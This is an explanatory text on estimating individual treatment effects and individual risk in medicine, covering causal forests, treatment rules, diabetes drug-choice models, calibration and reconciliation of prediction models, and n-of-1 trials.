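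## Estimating who benefits from a treatment

An interaction test compares groups that are already defined, such as Artera's model-positive and model-negative men. Often no such groups exist, and a doctor wants to know how much a drug helps people with a similar age, blood tests and medical history to the patient's. Researchers can estimate this from a trial and turn the estimates into a treatment rule, a function that takes a patient's characteristics and returns a treatment.

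The usual starting point is to imagine two outcomes for every patient. Y(1) is what happens with the treatment and Y(0) is what happens without it. Statisticians call these potential outcomes, because each patient experiences only one of them. The patient's own benefit, Y(1) − Y(0), therefore stays hidden, but researchers can estimate the average benefit among similar patients. This is the conditional average treatment effect:

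τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

Here x stands for characteristics such as "aged 70, with kidney disease", and E for the average among patients who have them. If the outcome is 1 for a patient who survives two years and 0 for one who doesn't, an effect of 0.10 means that 10 more of every 100 such patients survive two years with the drug than without it. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues, 2026) points out that this average doesn't identify the benefit to any one patient.

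### Estimating the effect from a trial

Suppose a trial gives a heart drug to a random half of its patients and records who is alive after two years. In the simplest method, researchers train one model on the treated patients and another on the untreated patients, each to predict survival from the same characteristics. They then run a new patient's data through both. If the models predict 70% survival with the drug and 60% without it, the estimated effect for that patient is 10 percentage points.

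The weakness of this method is that each model is trained to predict survival, not the difference in survival between treatments. If the two predictions are off by 5 points in opposite directions, a real gain of 10 points will look like 0 or 20. The problem is worse when one group is much smaller, because its model has less data and may miss patterns that the other model finds, and the difference between the models then looks like a difference in benefit.

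A causal forest estimates the difference directly. Acharya and Yener trace it to the economists Susan Athey and Guido Imbens, who proposed decision trees that divide patients by treatment effect, and to Stefan Wager and Athey, who combined many such trees. It works as follows:

1. The program draws a random sample of patients and divides it into two halves.
2. It uses the first half to choose the cuts. It tries many (age above 65, say, or poor kidney function), keeps the one that makes the drug's effect differ most between the two sides, and repeats this within each side until the groups are small.
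3. It sorts the second half of the patients into the finished groups. In each group it estimates the effect from these patients alone, as survival among the treated minus survival among the untreated.
4. It repeats all this on new random samples, often thousands of times, and combines the trees.

The program picks cuts that make the effects look different in the first half, and some of that difference is due to chance. The second half played no part in choosing the cuts, so chance doesn't systematically exaggerate the differences there. However, each tree estimates its effects from only half of its sample.

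For a new patient, the forest in effect compares past patients, giving more weight to those the trees more often put in the same final group as the new patient. Because the trees split on characteristics that seem to change the drug's effect, irrelevant measurements have less influence than they would in an ordinary search for similar patients. *Causal Clustering for Conditional Average Treatment Effects Estimation and Subgroup Discovery* (Wang, Ayer and Yang, 2025) uses these weights to measure how similar two patients are.

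The doubly robust score corrects the two models' predictions with what actually happened to each patient:

score = μ₁(x) − μ₀(x) + A × (Y − μ₁(x)) / e(x) − (1 − A) × (Y − μ₀(x)) / (1 − e(x))

The predictions with and without the drug are μ₁ and μ₀. A is 1 for a treated patient and 0 for an untreated one, and e(x) is the probability that a patient like this one gets the drug, which is 0.5 in the imaginary trial. If a treated patient's predictions are 0.70 with the drug and 0.60 without it, the difference is 0.10. Her score is 0.10 + (1 − 0.70)/0.5 = 0.70 if she survives and 0.10 + (0 − 0.70)/0.5 = −1.30 if she dies.

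The average score over many patients is a sensible estimate of benefit, but neither number is a sensible estimate for her alone. If 70% of treated patients like her survive, their scores average 0.7 × 0.70 − 0.3 × 1.30 = 0.10, the predicted benefit. If the model for treated patients is wrong and 80% of them survive, their scores average 0.30. Untreated patients' scores still average 0.10, so the overall average is 0.20, the true effect. The score is called "doubly robust" because its average is right if either the predictions or the treatment probabilities are right, and researchers know the probabilities in a randomised trial.

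Researchers can train another model on the scores to estimate τ(x), or average the scores to check someone else's estimates. Either way, the models that make predictions for a patient must not have been trained on that patient's data, so researchers use cross-fitting, which splits the data as in cross-validation.

### From estimates to a rule

The simplest rule treats everyone whose estimated effect is above a threshold. The value of a rule is the average outcome if every patient got the treatment it selects:

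V(rule) = E[Y(rule(X))]

A trial can be used to estimate a treatment rule's value, meaning the average outcome if every patient were treated according to the rule, even though nobody in the trial followed it. By chance, about half the patients received the treatment the rule would have chosen for them, and their average outcome estimates the rule's value. Doubly robust estimates also use the other patients, through model predictions.

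The right comparison for a treatment rule is the better of two policies that need no model, treating everyone and treating no one. In the table, 60% of patients survive without the drug. The drug raises survival by 10 percentage points in 60% of patients, and the two columns differ in its effect on the other 40%. The rule perfectly identifies the patients who benefit most.

| Survival under each policy | The others lose 5 points | The others gain 2 points |
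|---|---|---|
| Treat no one | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Treat everyone | 64.0% | 66.8% |
| Treat only the big gainers | 66.0% | 66.0% |

The effect varies between patients in both columns, but the rule raises survival only in the first. In the second, treating everyone is better, unless the side effects outweigh a gain of 2 points. Researchers can allow for side effects by choosing in advance the smallest benefit that justifies treatment, called the margin.

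### Why the best-looking subgroup disappoints

Suppose a drug raises survival by 5 points in everyone, and a researcher divides a trial of 2,000 patients into 20 subgroups of 100. With 50 treated and 50 untreated patients in each subgroup, and survival near 50%, each estimate has a standard error of about 10 points. The largest of 20 such estimates is on average about 1.9 standard errors above the true effect, so the best subgroup will seem to gain about 24 points and the worst will seem to lose about 14. In a new trial, both subgroups would gain about 5 points on average.

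An ordinary confidence interval isn't valid for a subgroup picked because it looked best in the data, since the calculation assumes that the researcher chose the subgroup beforehand. Bi and colleagues note that small groups are the hardest to estimate and the easiest to discover by chance. The remedy is to find the subgroup in one set of patients and measure its benefit in another. Some trials are designed so that researchers develop a score and a cut-off on the first part of the data, then test the treatment among high scorers in the part they held back. Xi, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Subgroup Identification and Individualized Treatment Policies*, recommend this design for confirming that a subgroup benefits.

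The same caution applies to choosing among methods. Acharya and Yener compared rules built on several kinds of clustering with rules built on a tree of estimated effects, using two non-randomised health datasets. The method that did best on held-back patients varied by question, and no difference between methods was statistically significant. The tree produced groups with more uniform effects, but not consistently better rules.

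### Testing first, then building a rule

Xi and colleagues propose a two-stage workflow. In the first stage, researchers test whether the treatment's effect varies at all, whether any group gains more than the margin, or whether particular characteristics named in advance change the effect. If they find nothing, they report that and stop. Otherwise, in the second stage, they estimate effects, build a treatment rule, and compare its value with the value of treating everyone and of treating no one. They can also cap the share of treated patients whose benefit falls short of the margin, for example at 10%.

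Xi and colleagues tried this on simulated trials of 2,000 patients each, 200 for each of three situations. When the drug raised everyone's odds of a good outcome by the same factor, 8.5% of trials passed the first stage, more than the usual 5% because passing either of two tests was enough. When the effect varied weakly between patients, 65% passed, and the rule improved the chance of a good outcome by 1.7 percentage points over the better simple policy. When the drug harmed some patients and strongly helped others, every trial passed and the gain was 5.6 percentage points.

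These gains are slightly overstated because Xi and colleagues tried many thresholds and kept the one with the highest estimated value. This selection probably explains why they found a gain of 0.2 points even in the first situation.

One analysis of ACTG 175, an HIV trial from the 1990s, compared zidovudine alone with zidovudine plus a second drug in 1,578 patients. A good outcome was 96 weeks without an event such as worsening disease. The first stage of the analysis found clear evidence that the effect varied with patients' characteristics (p = 0.002), especially with a score of how well they managed daily activities. But when a causal forest ranked patients by expected benefit, the ranking was barely better than chance, and the best rule was to give nearly everyone the combination. A trial can show that a treatment's effect varies without providing enough information to identify who should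 go without it.

No threshold met the 10% limit on harm either. Xi and colleagues conclude that well over 10% of patients don't benefit, but their calculation can't support this. They count patients as harmed if their doubly robust score is zero or less. With a yes/no outcome, the formula gives a negative score to nearly every treated patient who does badly and every untreated patient who does well, whatever the drug's effect. If the heart drug raised everybody's survival from 60% to 70%, this method would count 45% of patients as harmed. In a trial that treats half its patients, a drug would have to raise survival by 80 percentage points to bring this count down to 10%. Averaging the scores within groups of patients with similar predicted benefits would be better, because most of the noise would cancel out.

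### Diabetes: clusters against simple measurements

Type 2 diabetes is a good test case because doctors can choose among several kinds of drug after metformin, and researchers have tried both grouping patients into subtypes and estimating benefit directly. Ahlqvist, Storm and colleagues (2018), in *Novel subgroups of adult-onset diabetes and their association with outcomes*, studied 8,980 adults in southern Sweden who were newly diagnosed with diabetes. They grouped patients by age at diagnosis, body mass index, HbA1c, estimates of insulin production and insulin resistance, and the presence of an antibody typical of type 1 diabetes. Patients with the antibody formed one group, and k-means divided the rest into four.

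| Cluster | Share of patients | Typical features |
|---|---|---|
| Severe autoimmune | 6% | Antibody present, early onset, little insulin |
| Severe insulin-deficient | 18% | Early onset, little insulin, high HbA1c; most eye disease |
| Severe insulin-resistant | 15% | Obesity, insulin resistance; most kidney disease |
| Mild obesity-related | 22% | Obesity without marked insulin resistance |
| Mild age-related | 39% | Late onset, modest abnormalities |

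The insulin-resistant patients developed moderately severe kidney disease at more than three times the rate of the mild age-related group, after adjustment for age and sex. Ahlqvist and colleagues suggested that the clusters could guide the choice of drugs, but they didn't test this. They wrote that they couldn't claim the clusters had different causes.

Other researchers have often found the same clusters, but mostly by methods that assume there are four. *Type 2 diabetes subtypes for precision medicine* (Mori, Herder and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 43 replication studies. Only 18 let the data determine the number of clusters, and seven of those found the same four type 2 groups. The paper also describes a study in which researchers simulated patients with realistic correlations between measurements but no distinct groups, and k-means still returned the four clusters.

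The clusters could be useful for choosing drugs whether or not they are real. Dennis, Shields and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Disease progression and treatment response in data-driven subgroups of type 2 diabetes*, using data from two randomised trials. In one of them, ADOPT, 4,351 newly diagnosed patients had received metformin, a sulfonylurea (which makes the pancreas release more insulin) or a thiazolidinedione (which makes the body respond better to insulin). Thiazolidinediones lowered HbA1c most in the insulin-resistant cluster, and sulfonylureas lowered it most in the mild age-related cluster.

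The researchers then built two rules from ADOPT. One chose the best drug for each patient's cluster. The other used a separate model for each drug to estimate HbA1c from sex, age at diagnosis, body mass index and current HbA1c. The researchers tested both rules on 4,057 patients in a second trial, RECORD. For each rule, some patients had by chance received a drug it would have advised against, because the predicted result was at least 3 mmol/mol worse than with the best drug. The other patients had better HbA1c, by 1.8 mmol/mol under the cluster rule and by 3.9 mmol/mol under the rule based on simple measurements.

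The second rule was better because it used the measurements themselves, which contain more information than cluster labels. For example, Mori and colleagues describe two women who differ only in body mass index, 30.0 versus 30.5, but fall into different clusters.

The benefits are small. They are differences in the area under the HbA1c curve over three years, and they correspond to average gaps of only about 0.6 and 1.3 mmol/mol for the two rules (1 mmol/mol is 0.09 points on the percentage scale). Dennis and colleagues chose the three-year mark because the three drugs' average results in ADOPT were about equal then. Sulfonylureas do better early and thiazolidinediones later. Sorting patients helps most when no drug is better on average, so the choice of three years probably favoured both rules.

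### A model for choosing among five drug classes

*A five-drug class model using routinely available clinical features to optimise prescribing* (Dennis, Young and colleagues, 2025) describes a later, larger model from the same research group. The model predicts a patient's HbA1c after 12 months on each of five drug classes and ranks the classes. Besides the two classes above, it covers SGLT2 inhibitors (which make the kidneys pass sugar into the urine), GLP-1 receptor agonists (mostly injections, which also reduce appetite) and DPP-4 inhibitors (pills that act more weakly on the same hormone system).

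The model is a regression with the drug as one of its inputs. Nine routinely recorded characteristics, including sex, age, body mass index and kidney function, can change the predicted difference between drugs. Others, such as smoking, affect the predicted HbA1c but not the difference between drugs. The data came from English general practices and cover 100,107 occasions when doctors started patients on these drugs.

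Because nobody had randomised these patients, the estimates rest on assumptions that a trial largely secures by design:

- Consistency: the recorded outcome is the one that belongs to the recorded treatment. The practice records had no data on whether patients took their pills, which blurs this.
- Unconfoundedness: among patients with the same recorded characteristics, the doctor's choice of drug has nothing to do with how they would have done on each drug. If doctors gave injections mainly to patients who seemed determined to lose weight, GLP-1 drugs would look better than they are.
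- Positivity: every kind of patient has some chance of getting each drug. Otherwise the model has to extrapolate. Where the chance is only 2%, the doubly robust score divides by 0.02, so one patient's prediction error counts fifty times over.

More data can help with rare combinations of patient and drug, but it can't correct for confounders that nobody recorded. The table shows how unevenly doctors prescribed the drugs.

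| Drug class | Share of the prescriptions used to build the model | Average body mass index | Share of all patients for whom the model ranks it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPP-4 inhibitors | 39% | 32.0 | Under 0.01% |
| Sulfonylureas | 35% | 31.9 | 28% |
| SGLT2 inhibitors | 13% | 33.6 | 29% |
| Thiazolidinediones | 8% | 31.2 | 10% |
| GLP-1 receptor agonists | 4% | 37.8 | 33% |

(The last column covers all 212,166 prescriptions, including those held back for testing, and counts a patient once for each new drug.) The model most often recommends the drugs for which it had the fewest and most unusual patients, ranking them first for 72% of women and 9% of men.

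Dennis and colleagues tested the model on regions of England and later years that they had held back. They matched patients whose doctor had prescribed the model's first choice with similar patients who got another drug. In the held-back regions, HbA1c after 12 months was 5.3 mmol/mol lower with the model's first choice (interval 4.9 to 5.7), and the model had predicted 5.3. In the later years it was 5.0 lower (4.3 to 5.6), and the model had predicted 5.2. This is good evidence that the model's predictions hold in other English practices, but any confounding in the original data probably affected the held-back data in the same way. The analysis also left out patients who stopped the drug or added another before the HbA1c test, and these would include many for whom it had failed.

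Randomised trials provide a better check. In TriMaster, each participant took a DPP-4 inhibitor, an SGLT2 inhibitor and a thiazolidinedione in random order. The model predicted an average advantage of 2.3 mmol/mol for the drug it ranked higher in each pair, and the observed advantage was 1.9 (interval 1.4 to 2.4). The researchers had first adjusted the model's average predictions to fit the trial, so the result mainly supports its predictions of how the drugs' relative effects vary between patients. Two other trials also agreed with the predictions. None of the three included a GLP-1 drug. Cardoso, Young and colleagues (2024), who built an earlier model comparing GLP-1 drugs with SGLT2 inhibitors in *Phenotype-based targeted treatment of SGLT2 inhibitors and GLP-1 receptor agonists*, wanted a randomised test of that comparison but knew of no suitable trial with data available for sharing.

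The headline gain of 5 mmol/mol is measured against what doctors had prescribed. Many of those prescriptions were for DPP-4 inhibitors, which the model ranks first for almost nobody. Some of the gain may therefore come from avoiding one weak class of drug, which doctors could do without a model. Comparing the model's choices with giving everyone the best single class would show the value of sorting patients.

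Patients on the model's first choice also had fewer heart problems (adjusted hazard ratio 0.85) and less worsening of kidney disease (0.71) over five years. These figures are weak evidence that sorting patients helps, because the model's first choice was an SGLT2 inhibitor or a GLP-1 drug in 62% of cases. The researchers acknowledge that both classes protect the heart and kidneys regardless of blood sugar.

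### When one treatment is best for everyone

The physiologist Michael Joyner and the epidemiologist Nigel Paneth, prominent critics of precision medicine, doubt that it will improve public health as much as its advocates promise. One statistical version of this objection is that effects may vary between patients while the same treatment remains best for nearly all of them. Suppose a drug's benefit averages 10 points and varies between kinds of patient with a standard deviation of 3. If the variation follows a bell curve, the drug harms about one patient in 2,300, so a perfect rule for choosing whom to treat would barely improve the average outcome over treating everyone. If the average benefit is only 1 point, with the same variation, the drug harms 37% of patients, and a perfect rule improves the average outcome by about 0.8 points.

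Mori and colleagues describe a diabetes trial that fits the same pattern as ACTG 175. It compared a GLP-1 drug with an SGLT2 inhibitor in 126 patients from the insulin-deficient cluster and 113 from the insulin-resistant one. The GLP-1 drug lowered HbA1c more in both clusters, by 8.6 and 7.8 mmol/mol respectively, and the difference between clusters was not significant. However, the trial lasted only six months and measured blood sugar, whereas supporters of the clusters care more about protecting insulin-resistant patients' hearts and kidneys. Its entry criteria also made the two groups more alike than they are in ordinary practice.

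The 2022 paper *Diabetes precision medicine* describes many approaches in the field as "spuriously precise", too complex and too focused on blood sugar. It recommends concentrating on treatments and policies that are effective and affordable on average for a wide range of patients.

Defenders of treatment rules reply that the objection is strongest when the choice is whether to give a clearly effective drug. It is weaker when several drugs are about equally good on average, as in ADOPT at three years, because even modest variation between patients then changes which drug is best. They add that cost matters less for a model that uses nine measurements most clinics already have. *Diabetes precision medicine* itself calls this kind of approach promising, though in need of more trials. A health service that can't afford GLP-1 drugs for everyone can remove them from the five-drug model and still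 use it to choose among cheaper pills.

The model's usefulness will also depend on newer drugs. Dennis and colleagues left out injected semaglutide and tirzepatide, which lower blood sugar so strongly that the model will probably need recalibrating before it can include them. If one of them proves best for nearly everyone who can take it, the model will mainly be useful for patients who can't take it or can't get it.

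## What a prediction about one person means

The five-drug diabetes model predicts the average result among patients who share certain characteristics, but each patient wants to know their own result. In 2013 the actress Angelina Jolie explained in the *New York Times* why she had chosen to have both breasts removed. She carried a faulty BRCA1 gene, and her doctors had put her risk of breast cancer at 87%, although she added that the risk "is different in the case of each woman". *On Individual Risk*, by the statistician Philip Dawid (2014), uses her article to show how hard such numbers are to interpret. Researchers can count how many of 100 women with a mutation develop cancer, but one woman either develops it or doesn't, so no measurement of her alone could confirm or refute the 87%. An individual risk is a frequency in a group, and whoever builds the model chooses the group.

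### The reference class problem

Dawid imagines a man called Sam who wants to know his risk of dying within a year. A researcher could look up the death rate among men of Sam's age, among those who also smoke, or among smokers of his age who exercise, and the rate would differ for each group. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach called this the problem of the reference class in 1949. Adding more facts about Sam may not solve it, because each one shrinks the group until Sam is its only member, and Dawid sees no reason to expect the risk to settle at a stable value along the way. He calls the death rate in a matched group an "individualized" risk, and he doubts that an objective individual risk, belonging to Sam alone, exists at all.

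Philosophers disagree about how much this matters. *Reviving Frequentism* (2021) reports Alan Hájek's argument that basically every interpretation of probability has some version of the problem. He distinguishes whether a correct group exists from whether anyone could identify it, and the second question remains even if a correct group exists. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that the ambiguity is not really a problem. Even if that is right as philosophy, a doctor with two different probabilities for one patient still has to decide which to act on.

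### Two calibrated models, one patient

Suppose 400 patients differ in whether they smoke and whether they carry a certain mutation. One company sells a model that uses only smoking status, and another sells one that uses only the mutation.

| Patients | Number | Fall ill | Risk from the smoking model | Risk from the mutation model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 10 | 20% | 20% |
| Smoke only | 100 | 30 | 40% | 20% |
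| Mutation only | 100 | 30 | 20% | 40% |
| Both | 100 | 50 | 40% | 40% |

Both models are perfectly calibrated. Each gives 200 patients a 40% risk, and 80 of those patients fall ill. They also have the same AUC (0.62) and the same Brier score (0.20), which is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 if the patient falls ill, 0 if not). But the smoking model gives a smoker without the mutation a 40% risk, while the mutation model gives her a 20% risk. If doctors treat everyone with a predicted risk above 25%, she will be treated only if her hospital uses the smoking model.

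A doctor who knows both facts can tell her 30%, which is a better estimate than either number. A model that uses all four groups has a Brier score of 0.19. But 30% is an average too. If half of the 100 patients like her have high blood pressure and a risk of 50%, and the other half have a risk of 10%, measuring her blood pressure would change her estimate again, to 50% or 10%. In *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*, the physician Ralph Stern (2010) argues that disagreement between valid models must be substantial, because medicine has so many risk factors to choose from.

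Models can give the same patient different risks even when they use the same facts. Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, built five models to diagnose deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot usually in the leg, from the same six facts about 6,087 patients. The models had similar AUCs, from 0.81 to 0.84, but one patient's risk was 36% according to logistic regression, 37% according to a neural network and 3% according to a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Part of the disagreement came from poor calibration in two of the models, including the random forest. Logistic regression and the neural network were both well calibrated, but at the usual threshold of 2%, which is low because a missed clot can kill, logistic regression flagged 98% of the patients with clots and the neural network flagged 82%. The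 neural network also raised far fewer false alarms.

A developer can even get different predictions for the same patient by training the same neural network twice on the same data, because training starts from random values. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, retrained several models 100 times each on simulated patients. For patients whose true risk was between 40% and 50%, they measured the range that contained the middle 95% of the predictions. With a new sample of 500 training patients each time, the range was 26 percentage points wide for logistic regression and 49 for a two-layer neural network. When they kept the data fixed and changed only the random start, the ranges were 0 and 14 points. They call the two sources of variation comparable in their abstract, although the random start caused much less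 variation in these figures. Still, 14 points is a lot for a patient near a treatment threshold. With 5,000 new patients each time, the ranges narrowed to 8 points for logistic regression and 15 for the neural network.

In real data on deaths after a heart attack, the neural networks' predictions varied most for high-risk patients. These patients were far above the 7% threshold, so the variation would seldom have changed the treatment decision. A locked model gives a patient the same prediction every time, so its users don't see that another training run would have produced a different one.

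### Calibration over many groups

Ordinary calibration is a weak requirement. In Dawid's example, it rains every second day and a forecaster always announces a 50% chance of rain, which is perfectly calibrated but useless. A stricter test would also check the forecasts on odd days alone, and on any other set of days that one could pick out using the forecaster's information. Dawid shows that two forecasters who use the same information and pass every such test must agree in the long run. But this result holds only in the limit, and changing any finite number of forecasts would not affect it, so it does not determine any one person's risk.

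Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, proposed a version for finite data called multicalibration. A model must be calibrated within every group on a long list, and the groups may overlap. The procedure for correcting an existing model is:

1. List the groups, such as smokers, women over 60, and women over 60 who smoke.
2. Within each group, take the patients who received about the same prediction and compare it with the share who had the outcome.
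3. If the gap is larger than a chosen tolerance, shift those patients' predictions to close it.
4. Repeat until no gap remains, since a correction for one group can upset another.

In the example above, the smoking model fails this test among carriers of the mutation. It predicts a 20% risk for 100 carriers, of whom 30 fall ill, and a 40% risk for another 100, of whom 50 fall ill. Correcting it for carriers and non-carriers produces 10%, 30%, 30% and 50%, the actual frequencies in the four rows. Correcting the mutation model for smokers and non-smokers gives the same result, so the two models no longer disagree.

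Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that the procedure ends, and that the number of patients it needs grows only logarithmically with the number of groups. Halving the tolerance multiplies their bound on the number of patients by about 45. They also prove that correcting a model raises its average squared error by less than six times the tolerance. With a tolerance of one percentage point, that limit is 0.06, but in the example the best model's error is only 0.02 lower than that of a model that gives everybody 30%. The guarantee is therefore loose, although they show that any large change to the predictions must be an improvement.

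Multicalibration covers only specified groups that are reasonably large and can be identified from recorded data. Two multicalibrated models can still disagree about many individuals. Checking a finished product for multicalibration may also be hard. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) shows that estimating how far a given model falls short can take more computation than learning a multicalibrated one. *In-Training Multicalibrated Survival Analysis for Healthcare via Constrained Optimization* (2025) makes calibration in each subpopulation a condition of training, which avoids correcting models afterwards.

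### Reconciling two models

Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, start from the disagreement itself. If two models disagree about many patients, the outcomes of those patients must show that at least one of them is wrong. Their procedure, called Reconcile, uses data on which neither model was trained:

1. Find the patients whose two predictions differ by more than a chosen amount, such as 5 points.
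2. Separate those for whom the first model's prediction is higher from those for whom the second's is.
3. In each set, compare the share who had the outcome with each model's average prediction.
4. Take the worst mismatch, allowing for the size of the set, and shift that model's predictions for that set by the gap.
5. Repeat until the models disagree about fewer than a chosen share of patients, such as 1%.

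Four corrections are enough to make the smoking and mutation models agree on every patient. Both then predict 30% for patients with exactly one of the two features, and each model's Brier score falls from 0.20 to 0.195.

But the corrected models still predict 20% for patients with neither feature, of whom 10% fall ill, and 40% for patients with both, of whom 50% do. The two models already agreed on these patients, so Reconcile did not change their predictions. Both models were calibrated before the corrections, but neither is now, because the patients who balanced out these errors now have predictions of 30%. Roth and colleagues say the method guarantees that the models agree, not that they are correct. It also guarantees that each correction reduces the squared error and that the number of corrections is limited. A developer who wants calibration has to check for it afterwards.

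Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, tried Reconcile on five public datasets and found that pairs of models quickly became almost identical. The datasets cover subjects such as crime, income and credit, so the result is weak evidence about medical data. They also extended the method to estimates of treatment effects, where two models can disagree about who benefits. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) applies pairwise reconciliation to a whole set of models of similar accuracy.

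For some patients, the predictions still disagree after reconciliation. Roth and colleagues suggest either referring these patients to a panel of experts, which is feasible because there are few such cases, or using whichever prediction favours the person. Using the favourable prediction suits parole decisions better than medical ones. A higher predicted risk may get a patient a useful drug or expose her to needless side effects, so it is often unclear which prediction favours her.

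Reconciliation cannot reveal the individual risks behind a group's frequency. If 30 of 100 similar patients fall ill, each may have had a 30% chance, or 30 may have been certain to fall ill while the rest were safe. The data are the same in both cases unless somebody finds a measurement that distinguishes the 30 from the other 70.

### Responders

The statement that a drug "works in 70% of patients" is also ambiguous. Suppose nobody with a condition improves without treatment, and 70 of 100 patients improve in a trial of a new drug. The drug may always work for those 70 patients and never for the other 30, or it may work 70% of the time for everyone. Researchers could distinguish the two only by giving the drug to the same patients again.

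| Result of treating the same 100 patients twice | Always works for 70 of them | Works for everyone 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Improve both times | 70 | 49 |
| Improve once | 0 | 42 |
| Improve neither time | 30 | 9 |

In the first case, a test that identified the 70 would spare the other 30 a useless drug, but in the second there is no such group for a test to identify.

Senn (2018) argues in *Statistical pitfalls of personalized medicine* that researchers routinely assume, without evidence, that some patients consistently respond to a drug and others do not. Patients' symptoms vary from one occasion to the next, so a single measurement after treatment combines the drug's average effect, lasting differences in how ill patients are, lasting differences in how they respond to the drug, and chance variation on the day. An ordinary trial treats each patient once, so it cannot separate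 lasting differences in response from chance variation. Dividing patients into responders and non-responders at some cut-off then makes chance variation look like a lasting difference between patients.

Senn (2019) illustrates this with a review of paracetamol for headache that covered 23 studies and 6,000 patients. Two hours after treatment, 59% of patients on paracetamol had at worst a mild headache, compared with 49% on placebo. The reviewers concluded that 10% benefited. But the percentages would be the same if headaches ended at a constant rate and paracetamol made every headache a quarter shorter, in which case everybody would benefit. Even if only relief at two hours counts, the figures are consistent with anything from 10% of patients helped and none made worse off to 51% helped and 41% made worse off. The number needed to treat is 10 in every case, and Senn has repeatedly objected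 to reading it as one patient who benefits and nine who don't.

Genetic Literacy Project's *The problem with personalized medicine is that statistics are being misinterpreted* (2018), an excerpt from Senn's article, gives the results for 71 patients who took a lower and a higher dose of a drug on separate occasions. Twenty responded to both, 29 to neither, 14 to only the higher dose and 8 to only the lower one. A patient who truly responds to a low dose should also respond to a high one, so Senn concludes that response probably varies from occasion to occasion. Patients were still more consistent than chance alone would predict, since about 13 would have responded to both doses, not 20, if the two responses were unrelated. This consistency need not come from the drug, because some patients may have milder disease on every occasion.

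### Comparing the spread of outcomes

Researchers can check whether a drug's effect varies between patients without treating anyone twice. If the drug helps some patients much more than others, outcomes should usually be more spread out in the treated group than in the control group. *Does evidence support the high expectations placed in precision medicine?* made this comparison across published trials and found that in most of them the spread was about the same in both groups or smaller in the treated group. It concludes that precision medicine may have less scope than people assume.

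One reply is that the spread can stay the same or shrink while effects differ greatly. In terms of the potential outcomes from the previous section,

variance with drug = variance without drug + variance of benefit + 2 × covariance of benefit and outcome without drug

The last term is negative if a drug lowers high values more than low ones. Suppose half the patients have a systolic blood pressure of 160 and half have 140, and a drug lowers the first group's to 140 but doesn't change the second's. Every patient then has a pressure of 140, so the spread disappears even though the drug's effect differed between the groups.

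The comparison can also miss modest variation in benefit. If outcomes without the drug have a standard deviation of 10, and the drug's benefit has a standard deviation of 3 and is unrelated to those outcomes, the treated group's standard deviation is 10.4. A trial would need about 4,200 patients in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The evidence on spread makes large, unpredictable differences in response less likely, but it is compatible with small ones or with differences that depend on how ill a patient is.

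Supporters of treatment rules also reply that a rule can work without permanent responders if the average effect differs between groups a doctor can recognise, as the TriMaster diabetes trial suggested. Senn doesn't object to trials that test whether a drug works better in patients with a particular marker, such as the HER2 mutation in breast cancer.

*Time to reality check the promises of machine learning-powered precision medicine* describes predicting such differences as realistic mainly where a dominant cause, such as one gene, is easy to identify and target. Senn's objection therefore applies most strongly to claims about who "responds", and to searches for markers in conditions where nobody has shown that response is consistent.

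The same person's response to a treatment can vary widely. *How much variation in oocyte yield after controlled ovarian stimulation* studied how many eggs women produce in fertility treatment. If a woman produces nine eggs, its model predicts 7 to 12 when she repeats the same treatment, and 6 to 13 for another woman with similar characteristics. Doctors therefore have limited room to make the results more predictable by tailoring treatment.

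### Trials in a single patient

The direct way to measure individual response is to give one person both treatments several times. In a crossover trial, each patient takes two treatments in random order, usually with a break so that the first can wear off. A repeated crossover does this for several cycles, and a single-patient (n-of-1) trial does it with one person. Senn (2016) notes that random ordering within each of k cycles allows 2^k sequences. Six cycles allow 64, so a useless drug would look better than placebo in all six cycles in only about one trial in 64.

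Suppose a patient with chronic pain completes six cycles of drug and placebo, and pain is lower on the drug than on placebo by 2, −1, 3, 1, 0 and 1 points on a ten-point scale. The average difference is 1 point, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so even after twelve treatment periods the patient can't be sure that the drug helps.

Running the same trial in many patients shows whether their responses really differ. If one patient's result varies between cycles with a standard deviation of 2 points, averages over four cycles will vary between patients with a standard deviation of 1 by chance alone. If the observed averages have a standard deviation of 1.5, the true differences in response have a standard deviation of about 1.1 (the square root of 1.5² − 1²). Researchers can then improve each patient's estimate by moving it towards the group's average, which Bi and colleagues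 call partial pooling. A patient whose own average is 4 points, in a group averaging 2, gets an estimate of about 3.1. The shorter or noisier the patient's record, the further the estimate moves. So even the best estimate of one person's response depends partly on which group researchers choose.

These designs need a chronic disease that stays stable during the trial and a treatment whose effects appear and wear off reasonably quickly. *Causal Inference in the Age of Decision Medicine* explains that a crossover design addresses the missing potential outcome by observing one person over time and assuming that everything else relevant stays constant. Blood pressure, pain and asthma can meet these conditions. Diabetes can too, though its drugs act more slowly. In TriMaster, patients took each diabetes drug for only one period, so the trial can't separate a lasting individual response from chance.

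Nobody can run such a trial when the treatment is surgery or the outcome is a cure or death. A man can't have radiotherapy twice to see whether hormone therapy prevents a metastasis ten years later, and a patient with sepsis may die within days. For most of the cancer and intensive-care models described so far, individual response therefore can't be measured, and a product's report can contain only evidence about groups.

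### What a report can say to a patient

A report can describe what happened to people with the same result if it makes clear who those people were. The examples below use a hypothetical five-year risk of 2% from mammography software, Artera's figures from RTOG 9408, and the imaginary pain trial.

| Result | Wording the evidence can support | Wording it can't support |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score | "Of 1,000 women with a score like yours, about 20 develop breast cancer within five years." | "Your personal risk is 2.0%." |
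| Treatment-benefit marker | "Among men with your result, cancer spread within 15 years in about 14 of 100 after radiotherapy alone, and in 4 of 100 who also had hormone therapy." | "You will respond to hormone therapy." |
| Single-patient trial | "Your pain was 1 point lower on the drug on average, but the true difference could be zero." | "The drug works for you." |

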